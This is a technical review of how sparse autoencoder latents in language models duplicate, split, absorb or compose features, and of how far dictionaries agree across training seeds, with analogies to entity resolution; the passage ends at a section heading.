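# Deduplicating and Canonicalizing the Features Found by Unsupervised Interpretability Methods

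## What are learned features, and what would a canonical list of them be?

Unsupervised interpretability methods break the activity of a neural network into a long list of learned units, without anyone specifying which concepts to look for. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Its lists run from hundreds of units to tens of millions, and they include units that stand for the same thing, for pieces of one thing, or for things a reader can hardly tell apart. Deduplicating such a list means deciding which units are the same, and canonicalizing it means grouping the different expressions of one thing and giving each group a single identifier. Statisticians have worked on a similar problem since the 1940s and 1950s, when they began to match records of the same person. Researchers who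 extract facts from text later faced it when different phrases stated the same fact.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. This list, called the activation, can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A neuron is a single number in an activation, in the parts of the network where the architecture gives individual numbers their own role. Few neurons in large language models seem to stand for a single property of the text. Most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes interpretation harder.

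The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this by training small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does little harm as long as features rarely occur together. Superposition works much better in large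 spaces, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

Whether real language models work this way is less certain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

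### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x of n numbers into m numbers, where m is usually much larger than n:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

In words: multiply x by a matrix E, add a list of offsets b, and apply a function σ that turns negative results (in some designs also small positive ones) into zero. Most of the m numbers come out as zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the rest:

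x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

In words: start from a constant vector c and add the fixed vectors d₁ to dₘ, each scaled by its own number from the encoder. Each of these vectors is a decoder direction. Training adjusts E, b, c and the decoder directions so as to make a loss small over a large body of text:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty S on activity, weighted by the constant λ. In the original design, S is the sum of the encoder's outputs, because a count of the active units has no useful gradient for training. That design also fixes the length of the decoder directions. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking every output and lengthening every direction to compensate. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest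 outputs.

A latent is one unit of an SAE, made up of a rule for when it is active and the direction it adds. All the latents from one training run form a dictionary. A feature is a property that the model represents, whether one latent captures it, several do, or none does. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) also distinguishes latents from features, but much of the literature uses "feature" for both.

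The distinction matters because nobody has a list of the features, although anyone can list the latents of an SAE. Features are hard even to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The first includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", and the second excludes whatever humans do not yet understand. They used the third, while acknowledging that it is slightly circular.

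The same questions apply to transcoders and crosscoders, two methods related to the SAE. A transcoder predicts a model component's output from that component's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. A crosscoder learns a shared set of latents that reconstructs activations from several layers or several models at once.

### What "canonical" would mean

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (it comes in only one version), complete (it leaves out no feature that an explanation of the model needs) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The paper's experiments suggest that SAEs do not find such a set.

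Grouping latents can put duplicates under one name and perhaps bring two dictionaries closer to a common list. But it cannot add a feature that no latent captured, and it does not split a latent that combines two features. A canonicalized inventory can therefore still fall short of a canonical one.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call the requirement of "one unit per concept" non-redundancy. Even this requirement depends on how finely we divide concepts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". These latents could represent two parts of one concept or two separate concepts, and a user who studies spelling may well answer differently from one who studies capitalization.

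### Kinds of redundancy

Two latents are exact duplicates if they have the same direction and the same pattern of activity. Leask and colleagues show a pair that comes close, from two dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an early language model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Both latents were strongly active on the same inputs and made similar next tokens more likely, so a list made by pooling the two dictionaries would include that feature twice.

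Splitting happens when a larger dictionary has several narrower latents in place of a smaller dictionary's single broad latent. Leask and colleagues cite an example from earlier work in which a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

In composition, one latent represents a combination of independent features. Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, two of which are active for any coloured shape. A larger dictionary may instead have nine latents, one for each pairing, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Blue is then spread across three latents, with no latent for blue alone.

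Absorption occurs when a general latent is inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent has taken over there. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as aligned as the general latent with the direction a simple classifier uses to detect an initial S, but it was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching off the "short" latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but this effect was no longer significant after they removed the latent's "starts with S" component.

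Near-synonyms are latents whose descriptions seem to mean the same thing, though their activity may differ. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares chatbot answers with versions rewritten in a casual tone. Of the three latents that differed most between the two sets, one was labeled "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns" and another "Making text more informal and conversational". The labels alone don't show whether the two latents behave alike.

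Merging latents loses information unless they are exact duplicates. Merging the three base64 latents would discard a distinction that someone may need. A canonical list should instead link the "short" latent to "starts with S" and place "blue square" under both "blue" and "square".

### What redundancy costs a user

The most obvious problem is repetition in search results. The work on casual answers used latents as tags for texts. In its search for unknown differences between models, many latents were noisy or active on similar text, so it used a language model to relabel the latents, filter out the poor ones and condense the rest into a few statements.

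Redundancy can also make the most important concept in a ranking look minor, because attribution methods divide credit for a model's output among the active latents. If a concept contributes 0.9 in total through three latents at 0.3 each, all three rank below an unrelated latent at 0.5.

Copies of a feature need not be active together. Zhang and Wang describe "feature sharding", in which latents add nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small research model, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they were active 316 and 57 times and coincided only 7 times, but their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations where neither latent was naturally active changed the output in much the same way. An attribution would include whichever latent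 fitted the grammar of the sentence, but would not show what the two share. The evidence comes from one closely studied pair, tested on 18 prompts, so it establishes that sharding can occur but not how often.

Duplicate latents also make edits less effective, because if a user switches off one copy, the others keep working. Barez and colleagues use this as a diagnostic. When removing a latent fails to remove the concept from the model's responses, redundant latents may be expressing it. A user could mistake the same result for proof that the concept, or the latent, plays no role in the model.

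Counts of concepts also come out too high. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 33,554,432 latents. About 65% of these were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million, including repeats. The number of repeats depends on the test used to identify them. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant when the cosine similarity of their directions reached 0.7. In SAEs of the standard design, 26.1% of the ten latents with the largest share of total activity belonged to such a pair. This test compares only directions, so it counts sharded latents as well as true duplicates.

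### Two older problems of the same shape

If a register lists Katherine Moore, Catherine Moore and K. Moore, all with the same date of birth, the entries may refer to one person or three. Entity resolution is the task of deciding which records refer to the same thing, and it is hard when the records lack a unique identifier such as a birth number. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, give the example of the United States census, which often counts students twice, once at their university and once in their parents' household. The opposite error is to treat different people as one. The medical database MEDLINE at one time held 15,980 publications by a "J. Lee", which were clearly not all written by the same person.

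The usual procedure has four stages. The analyst puts the records into a common format, sorts them into blocks, decides which records within each block match (often with the help of a match score), and builds one representative record for each entity. Blocking reduces the number of comparisons, which would otherwise grow with the square of the number of records. A full comparison of the largest Claude dictionary would involve about 560 trillion pairs of latents.

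The second problem comes from open information extraction, which pulls triples of subject, relation phrase and object out of text without a fixed list of relations. One sentence may yield (Obama, was born in, Honolulu) and another (Barack Obama, is a native of, Honolulu). A program that treats different strings as different things stores two people and two relations. As Vashishth, Jain and Talukdar (2018) point out in *CESI*, a query for "Barack Obama" then misses every fact filed under "Obama". *Multi-View Clustering for Open Knowledge Base Canonicalization* (2022) describes the remedy, which is to cluster synonymous phrases into groups. Here "canonicalization" means the grouping, whereas Binette and Steorts use the word for the final step of building a representative record.

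*Joint Open Knowledge Base Canonicalization and Linking* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this grouping from linking, which attaches each phrase to an entry in a curated database such as DBpedia. Linking is mostly unavailable for latents because no curated database of a model's features exists, so anyone tidying a dictionary has to group its latents by comparing them with one another.

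The table pairs terms from the older fields with candidate counterparts among latents, and the whole pairing is a hypothesis to be tested. The lower half of the table assumes that, just as two relation phrases that join the same arguments may express one relation, two latents that are active on the same inputs and have the same effects may capture one feature.

| Older term | Example | Candidate counterpart (hypothesis) |
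|---|---|---|
| Record | The entry "Catherine Moore" | One latent, with its direction, its active inputs and its description |
| Entity | The person herself | A feature that the model represents |
| Relation phrase | "was born in" | A latent viewed as a link from inputs to effects on the output |
| Argument | "Obama", "Honolulu" | The inputs on which the latent is active, and the outputs that it makes more or less likely |

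## Why does one dictionary contain split, absorbed and duplicate latents?

An SAE's training loss does not measure whether a latent corresponds to a feature of the model. Several dictionary faults lower the sparsity penalty or leave it unchanged, without increasing reconstruction error.

### The arithmetic of the penalty

Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, b and s, and its activation for a blue square is b + s. An SAE with one latent per feature reconstructs this activation perfectly when both latents are active at strength 1. The original SAE design penalizes the sum of the latents' activities, which is 2 in this case.

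A single latent that points halfway between b and s can do the same work. Decoder directions in the original design have length 1, so this latent's direction is (b + s)/√2, and it must be active at strength √2, or about 1.41:

√2 × (b + s)/√2 = b + s

With the combined latent, the reconstruction is just as good, the penalty drops from 2λ to about 1.41λ, and one latent is active instead of two. Designs that keep only the k largest outputs don't have this penalty, but the combined latent still frees a place for another latent that can reduce the error. These benefits arise whenever the two features occur together, even if blue things are square no more often than chance.

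For r perpendicular features of equal strength, the sparsity penalty is r with separate latents and √r with a combined latent. The main limit on composition is the size of the dictionary. Three properties with ten possible values each need 30 separate latents but 1,000 combined ones, so a small dictionary can't hold the combinations, though a large one may. Variation in strength also limits composition, because a combined latent fixes the proportion of blue to square and reconstructs badly if that proportion changes between inputs.

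The same arithmetic shows why exact duplicates can survive training. Two identical latents, each at half the usual strength, give the same reconstruction and summed activity as one latent, so the original penalty does nothing to remove the second copy. A limit on the number of active latents does discourage such a pair, because it uses two of the allowed places. But neither the penalty nor the limit discourages copies that are active on different inputs, because each input then activates only one of them.

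| Input | Latents that rebuild it | Summed activity | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "Blue" and "square" | 2 | 2 |
| Blue square | "Blue square" | 1.41 | 1 |
| Blue | One "blue" latent | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | Two identical "blue" latents at half strength | 1 | 2 |
| Blue | One of two "blue" latents that are active in different contexts | 1 | 1 |

### Splitting

Leask and colleagues trace the base64 example to Bricken and colleagues, who described it in 2023 and conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the model's true features.

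A small dictionary may have room for only one latent for base64 text. That latent adds a general base64 direction, and the difference between letters and digits remains in the reconstruction error. A larger dictionary has room for one latent for letters and another for digits. If each of their directions includes the general base64 direction, each token needs only one active latent instead of a general one plus a specific one. Since every base64 token belongs to one of the specific kinds, the general latent is then no longer needed.

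The general direction remains as a component that the specific latents share, so two of them will have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if each is half general and half specific and the specific halves are perpendicular. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a dictionary that has separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, although the language model may well use that broader category.

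Chanin and colleagues measured splitting by training a classifier to recognize tokens with a given first letter, first from the best latent alone, then from the best two, and so on up to 15. If adding a latent raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) by more than 0.03, they counted a split. The second latent clearly raised the score for "L", because one latent covered lowercase and the other uppercase, but hardly changed it for "N". Splits were more common in SAEs with fewer active latents per token, as expected from the arithmetic. Chanin and colleagues do not consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, since a user can still find both latents and see what they have in common.

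### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent is still in the dictionary and seems to work. Chanin and colleagues first produced it in a toy setting with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made one rare feature occur only when the common one was also present, as "short" occurs only where "starts with S" is true. The latent for the common feature kept the right decoder direction but stopped activating when that rare feature was present. The latent for the rare feature now added both directions.

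They also proved that this lowers the loss. Call the general feature f₁ and the specific one f₂, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent's encoder looks for f₁ − δf₂, and the specific latent's decoder adds f₂ + δf₁. When both features are present, the general latent is active at 1 − δ and the specific latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

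which is exact for every δ. The average activity is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is. This falls steadily as δ rises. With the frequencies of the toy experiment, it goes from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof assumes that the specific latent's direction can grow longer than 1, which the original SAE design forbids. If its length stays at 1, the latent must have an activation of √(1 + δ²). At δ = 1, the sparsity penalty for an input with both features then falls from 2 to 1.41, rather than to 1, so absorption still lowers the loss, but by less.

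Absorption does not require a strict hierarchy. In another toy run, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent's activation was still lower when both features were present (0.67) than when the general feature was alone (1.00). When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent was weakly active on some inputs with both features and inactive on others. Chanin and colleagues call this weakened activation partial absorption. Checking only whether a latent is active would miss much of it.

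To test real language models, they chose a spelling task because its right answers are always clear. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on these activations for each letter and tested it on a held-out 20% of tokens. They then looked for the latent closest to each probe in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. No SAE performed as well as the probes. The "starts with S" latent that was inactive on "short" had an F1 score of 0.81, so anyone who judged it by the examples that activated it most strongly would probably have trusted it.

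To count absorption, Chanin and colleagues collected the tokens that a probe classified correctly but on which no latent for that letter was active. They estimated how much each remaining latent contributed to the model's preference for the correct letter over the others. A token counted as absorbed if the largest effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and the latent responsible had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the fraction of all correctly classified tokens that counted as absorbed.

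"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and a smaller number trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. The measured rates are probably too low, because the metric leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent is weakly active. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information to a later token. The thresholds were set by inspecting examples, and first letters form an unusually tidy hierarchy, so the rates may not carry over to vaguer concepts.

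### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary only divides the same features more finely. If so, a dictionary of any size would be complete, and the choice of size would be a matter of preference. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents.

SAE stitching inserts latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If inserting a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the stitched SAE is adding the same information twice. The inserted latent is then called a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

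Testing every combination would take too much computation, so decoder directions were used as a shortcut. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Each remaining latent was linked to the latents in the smaller dictionary whose similarity with it exceeded 0.7, and each connected group was swapped as a whole. The 0.7 threshold came from plotting similarity against the change in error. For two SAEs of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the threshold was 0.4 instead.

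The second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary has 1,536 latents, and 657 of them had no close counterpart in the smallest, which has 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a similarity of about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.589 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.293 higher. Inserting all the latents without a close counterpart into the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

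In this way Leask and colleagues could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Inserting novel latents raised the number of latents active per token, and swapping the connected groups lowered it again, because the larger dictionary encodes the same content with fewer active latents. They report that the swaps improved reconstruction on average, but in an appendix caption they write that the swaps generally increase the error, so only the gain in sparsity is clear.

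The experiment shows that the smaller dictionaries lack content that the larger ones have, but it cannot show that any dictionary is complete. Reconstruction error kept falling with every doubling of dictionary size, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.21 at 49,152 and 1.14 at 98,304, so there is no sign that the largest dictionary captured everything.

Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as expected if they combine those latents. But the cosine similarity threshold can miss combinations of three or more features. An equal blend of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.707 with each, just above the threshold, while an equal blend of three has a similarity of only 0.577. A latent for "large blue square" could therefore be classed as novel even if the smaller dictionary already had "large", "blue" and "square".

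### Taking latents apart

To look for composition directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It reconstructs each latent's direction from a few meta-latents. For the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, they used a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that start with "R". As a check, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with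 the 20% expected from guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many of the separate latents in a large dictionary thus seem to consist of parts that a small dictionary already contains.

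This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but it does not show what the atoms are. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may well have a component that none of the parts supply. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, with the same pressure towards sparse solutions, so there is no more reason to treat its units as final. A shared component also does not always mean that training fused independent features. Einstein was a scientist, and a model may include that fact in the direction it uses to represent him. Where a concept fills a continuous region, there may be no natural number of parts. Uniqueness, the third requirement for a canonical set, depends on whether repeated training returns the same latents.

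### Faults among the most active latents

An average over a whole dictionary gives the same weight to a latent that is active on every page as to one that is active once in a million tokens. Zhang and Wang argue that such averages hide the worst cases. They start from five criteria for a good dictionary. Four follow from the ideal of a one-to-one match between concepts and latents: non-redundancy, completeness, monosemanticity (one concept per latent) and the absence of latents that are never active. The fifth, sparsity on each input, is included instead because people cannot use an explanation with a thousand terms, however clear each term may be.

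The first four criteria conflict whenever the dictionary has the wrong size, and nobody knows the right size for a real model. If there are fewer latents than concepts, some concepts must share a latent or have none, and if there are more, some latents must duplicate others or stay inactive.

Zhang and Wang argue for testing redundancy by decoder directions alone because an encoder only determines when a latent is active, while the decoder determines what it adds. They also argue that training already removes latents with matching encoders, since one latent could replace the pair and reduce the penalty. This holds when the two decoder directions differ, but if they match as well, the replacement leaves the original penalty unchanged, as the table of costs shows. To support the decoder measure, they compared 95,206 pairs of latents and found that pairs with closer decoder directions tended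 to have descriptions closer in meaning (rank correlation 0.42).

The benchmark covers more than 600 SAEs, mostly on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The latents in each dictionary were divided into quarters by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activity on an input. Monosemanticity was tested by having a language model write a short description of a latent from the texts that activated the latent most strongly, then use the description to rank three new texts by how active the latent would be. Random guessing gets the whole order right one time in six.

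The rankings were fully correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, against 64.1% for the rest. This small gap appeared in 65.2% of the SAEs. It persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that were active about equally often and when, on six SAEs, they changed the models that wrote and judged the descriptions. The Gated and JumpReLU designs showed no significant gap, possibly because the versions in the benchmark were not very sparse. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 small, the most dominant quarter instead scored 2.7 points higher than the rest.

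The difference is larger for redundancy. In the median SAE, latents in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent, and the ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs. Ranking latents by activity will therefore tend to put duplicates at the top of the list.

The redundant pairs in the dominant quarter also had less similar encoders than those elsewhere (0.428 against 0.661), as expected if each copy responds to different contexts of the same feature. Among a wider set of pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions, which is the pattern of feature sharding. In another 15.3%, one latent was active mostly at positions where the other was also active, which fits a narrower latent paired with a more general one. These figures don't show whether the copies have the same effect on the model.

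### Nested dictionaries

If the loss produces these faults, a different loss may reduce them. The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and asks several initial segments of the list to reconstruct the activation on their own. For Gemma 2 2B they used 65,536 latents with segments that ended at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors:

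L(x) = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Here x̂₂₀₄₈ is the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents alone, and so on. The full loss also has a term to revive unused latents. Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes much later. If the general latent were inactive on "short", x̂₂₀₄₈ would lack the information that the word starts with S, and no later latent could supply it. Absorption now raises the error in the early terms of the loss, so the general latent remains active.

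Bussmann and colleagues compared the Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK, which has the same rule for choosing active latents but only one reconstruction. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. Each letter needed one latent on average instead of three. The Matryoshka SAE also showed less composition, with a meta-SAE explaining 42% of the variance in its decoder directions, against 55% for BatchTopK. It also did better in tests that remove one concept and check whether others remain.

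The design's reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. These drawbacks seem modest for a user who wants to interpret latents, but less acceptable where exact reconstruction matters. On models trained to play chess and Othello, the design showed no clear advantage.

The choice of segments in a Matryoshka SAE could also cause latents to mix features, because the inner segments are narrow dictionaries. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines what happens when a dictionary is too narrow for the features in its inputs. When one latent has to cover both a general feature and a specific feature that implies it, the latent mainly represents the general feature but mixes some of the specific one into both its encoder and its decoder. Adding a second latent removes this mixing but causes absorption instead.

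Matryoshka SAEs still have other faults. In Zhang and Wang's benchmark, their dominant quarter of latents scored 4.0 points below the rest, close to the 5.9-point gap in BatchTopK SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not ensure that SAEs learn the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Dictionaries divided among experts

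A mixture-of-experts SAE divides the latents into groups called experts, and a small network, the router, selects which experts process each activation. This is meant to save computation, but it can also create duplicate latents. In the Switch SAE, an earlier design, only one expert processes each activation. If a feature occurs in activations that go to different experts, each of those experts needs its own latent for the feature, because experts can't share latents.

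*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found many duplicate latents and proposed two changes. Its Scale SAE activates at least two experts at a time and keeps the largest outputs across all of them, so experts can combine their latents instead of each covering everything. It also increases the differences between encoders within an expert by subtracting their average, enlarging the remainder by a learned factor and adding the average back.

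They tested the design on GPT-2 with 24,576 latents and defined redundancy as the share of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to some other latent. They report 99% less redundancy and 24% lower reconstruction error than existing mixture-of-experts SAEs. Activating a second expert gave most of the benefit, and activating more added little. With 16 active experts and few active latents, performance fell sharply without the encoder adjustment.

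These figures are not comparable with Zhang and Wang's, whose threshold of 0.7 includes many more pairs. Xu and colleagues gave every design the same amount of computation per input, which left the ordinary SAEs with only 768 latents. Their results therefore compare the designs at equal computation, but don't show whether 24,576 latents in a single group would be more or less redundant than the same number divided among experts.

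Some duplicates remained even in the improved version. For the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, two of the eight most active latents belonged to the same expert and were both interpreted as representing Apple and its iOS software.

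## Do the same latents return when training is repeated?

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a different seed produces a different set of latents, an inventory built from one run partly reflects the choice of seed. A latent that appears with many seeds is a better candidate for the inventory, because its presence does not depend on one particular set of starting weights.

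Recurrence does not prove that a latent captures a feature. All the runs minimize the same loss, so a fault that lowers the loss, such as absorption, may return as reliably as a good latent. A latent that does not return may still capture a real feature that the other runs missed.

### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so latent 17 in one dictionary need not correspond to latent 17 in another. Any comparison of two dictionaries therefore has to begin by matching their latents, usually by the cosine similarity of their directions.

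Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second, so several latents may share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each latent at most once and maximizes the total similarity across pairs. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible one.

Suppose latent 1 has a similarity of 0.90 with P and 0.80 with Q, while latent 2 has 0.85 with P and 0.10 with Q. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both latents with P. One-to-one matching chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, so it pairs latent 1 with Q and latent 2 with P, for a total of 1.65 instead of 1.00, even though latent 1 is more similar to P.

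### From two runs to nine

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They ran the one-to-one matching twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine what each latent responds to. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared in dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% were shared in two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M.

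In the Pythia comparison, the similarities of the matched pairs formed a high cluster and a low cluster, so most latents had either a close match or a poor one.

Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds and found that about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero.

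Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given only a description of this latent could tell text that activated it from text that did not with 86.5% accuracy. But its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and a quite different description. Latents that returned in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a single run evidently misses some interpretable latents that another run finds.

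Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. The original design, which penalizes summed activity, gave more overlap than TopK, which keeps the k largest outputs. These effects help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the original design and smaller dictionaries, found more than 90% of latents in common.

Public dictionaries can share a random seed, which is worth checking before pooling them. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement among those SAEs is weaker evidence that latents recur than it may seem.

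### Ninety-six runs

Two dictionaries give only a yes or no for each latent. To estimate a rate, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. A latent's reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain at least one decoder direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more:

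p = (number of other dictionaries with a match) / 95

The mean p was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About half were stable (p ≥ 0.95), and about a tenth were unstable (p ≤ 0.05).

Automatic descriptions of unstable latents tended to mention spelling, such as the substring "Tor" at the start of words. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned things like the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable latents. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on a test of 100 latents.

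To measure how much each group contributes, Gerasimov and colleagues masked either N randomly chosen stable latents or 4N unstable ones, setting their activity to zero, and checked how much worse the reconstruction became. They masked more unstable latents because these are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%. A factor of about 2.4 would have been enough to offset that difference. Masking the unstable latents still barely changed the reconstruction, while masking a quarter as many stable ones did much more damage. The same was true of GPT-2's next-token predictions when the researchers put the altered reconstruction back into the model. Both measures are averages over ordinary text, however, so an unstable latent could still matter on the few inputs where it is active.

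The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Hardly any of the resulting latents were stable, although their automatic descriptions could still score well. Checking for recurrence therefore exposes a failure that a plausible description would hide.

### Why 30% and 75% are not comparable

The two studies used different models and different tests, so their figures don't show that recurrence more than doubled.

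| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of a feedforward layer | Running total passed from layer to layer |
| Latents per dictionary | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Directions compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Choice of partner | One-to-one, with both matchings in agreement | Nearest neighbour |
| Result | 30% shared | Mean reappearance probability of about 0.75 |

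The mean reappearance probability is the same kind of quantity as the 30%, because it equals the share of latents that have a match in another dictionary, averaged over the 95 comparisons. The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching also matters little here. The set of matched latents hardly changed when Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching, and Paulo and Belrose saw little difference either.

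Requiring the encoders to match too can greatly lower the share of latents that count as returning. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied both kinds of test to the same small SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of latents had a partner with a decoder similarity above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict test on encoder and decoder. Nobody has published both figures for the Llama dictionaries, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the test and how much from the model or the size of the dictionary.

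The effect of increasing the number of latents varies between models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 8% to 5% at layer 7 of GPT-2.

### Subspaces that return without their latents
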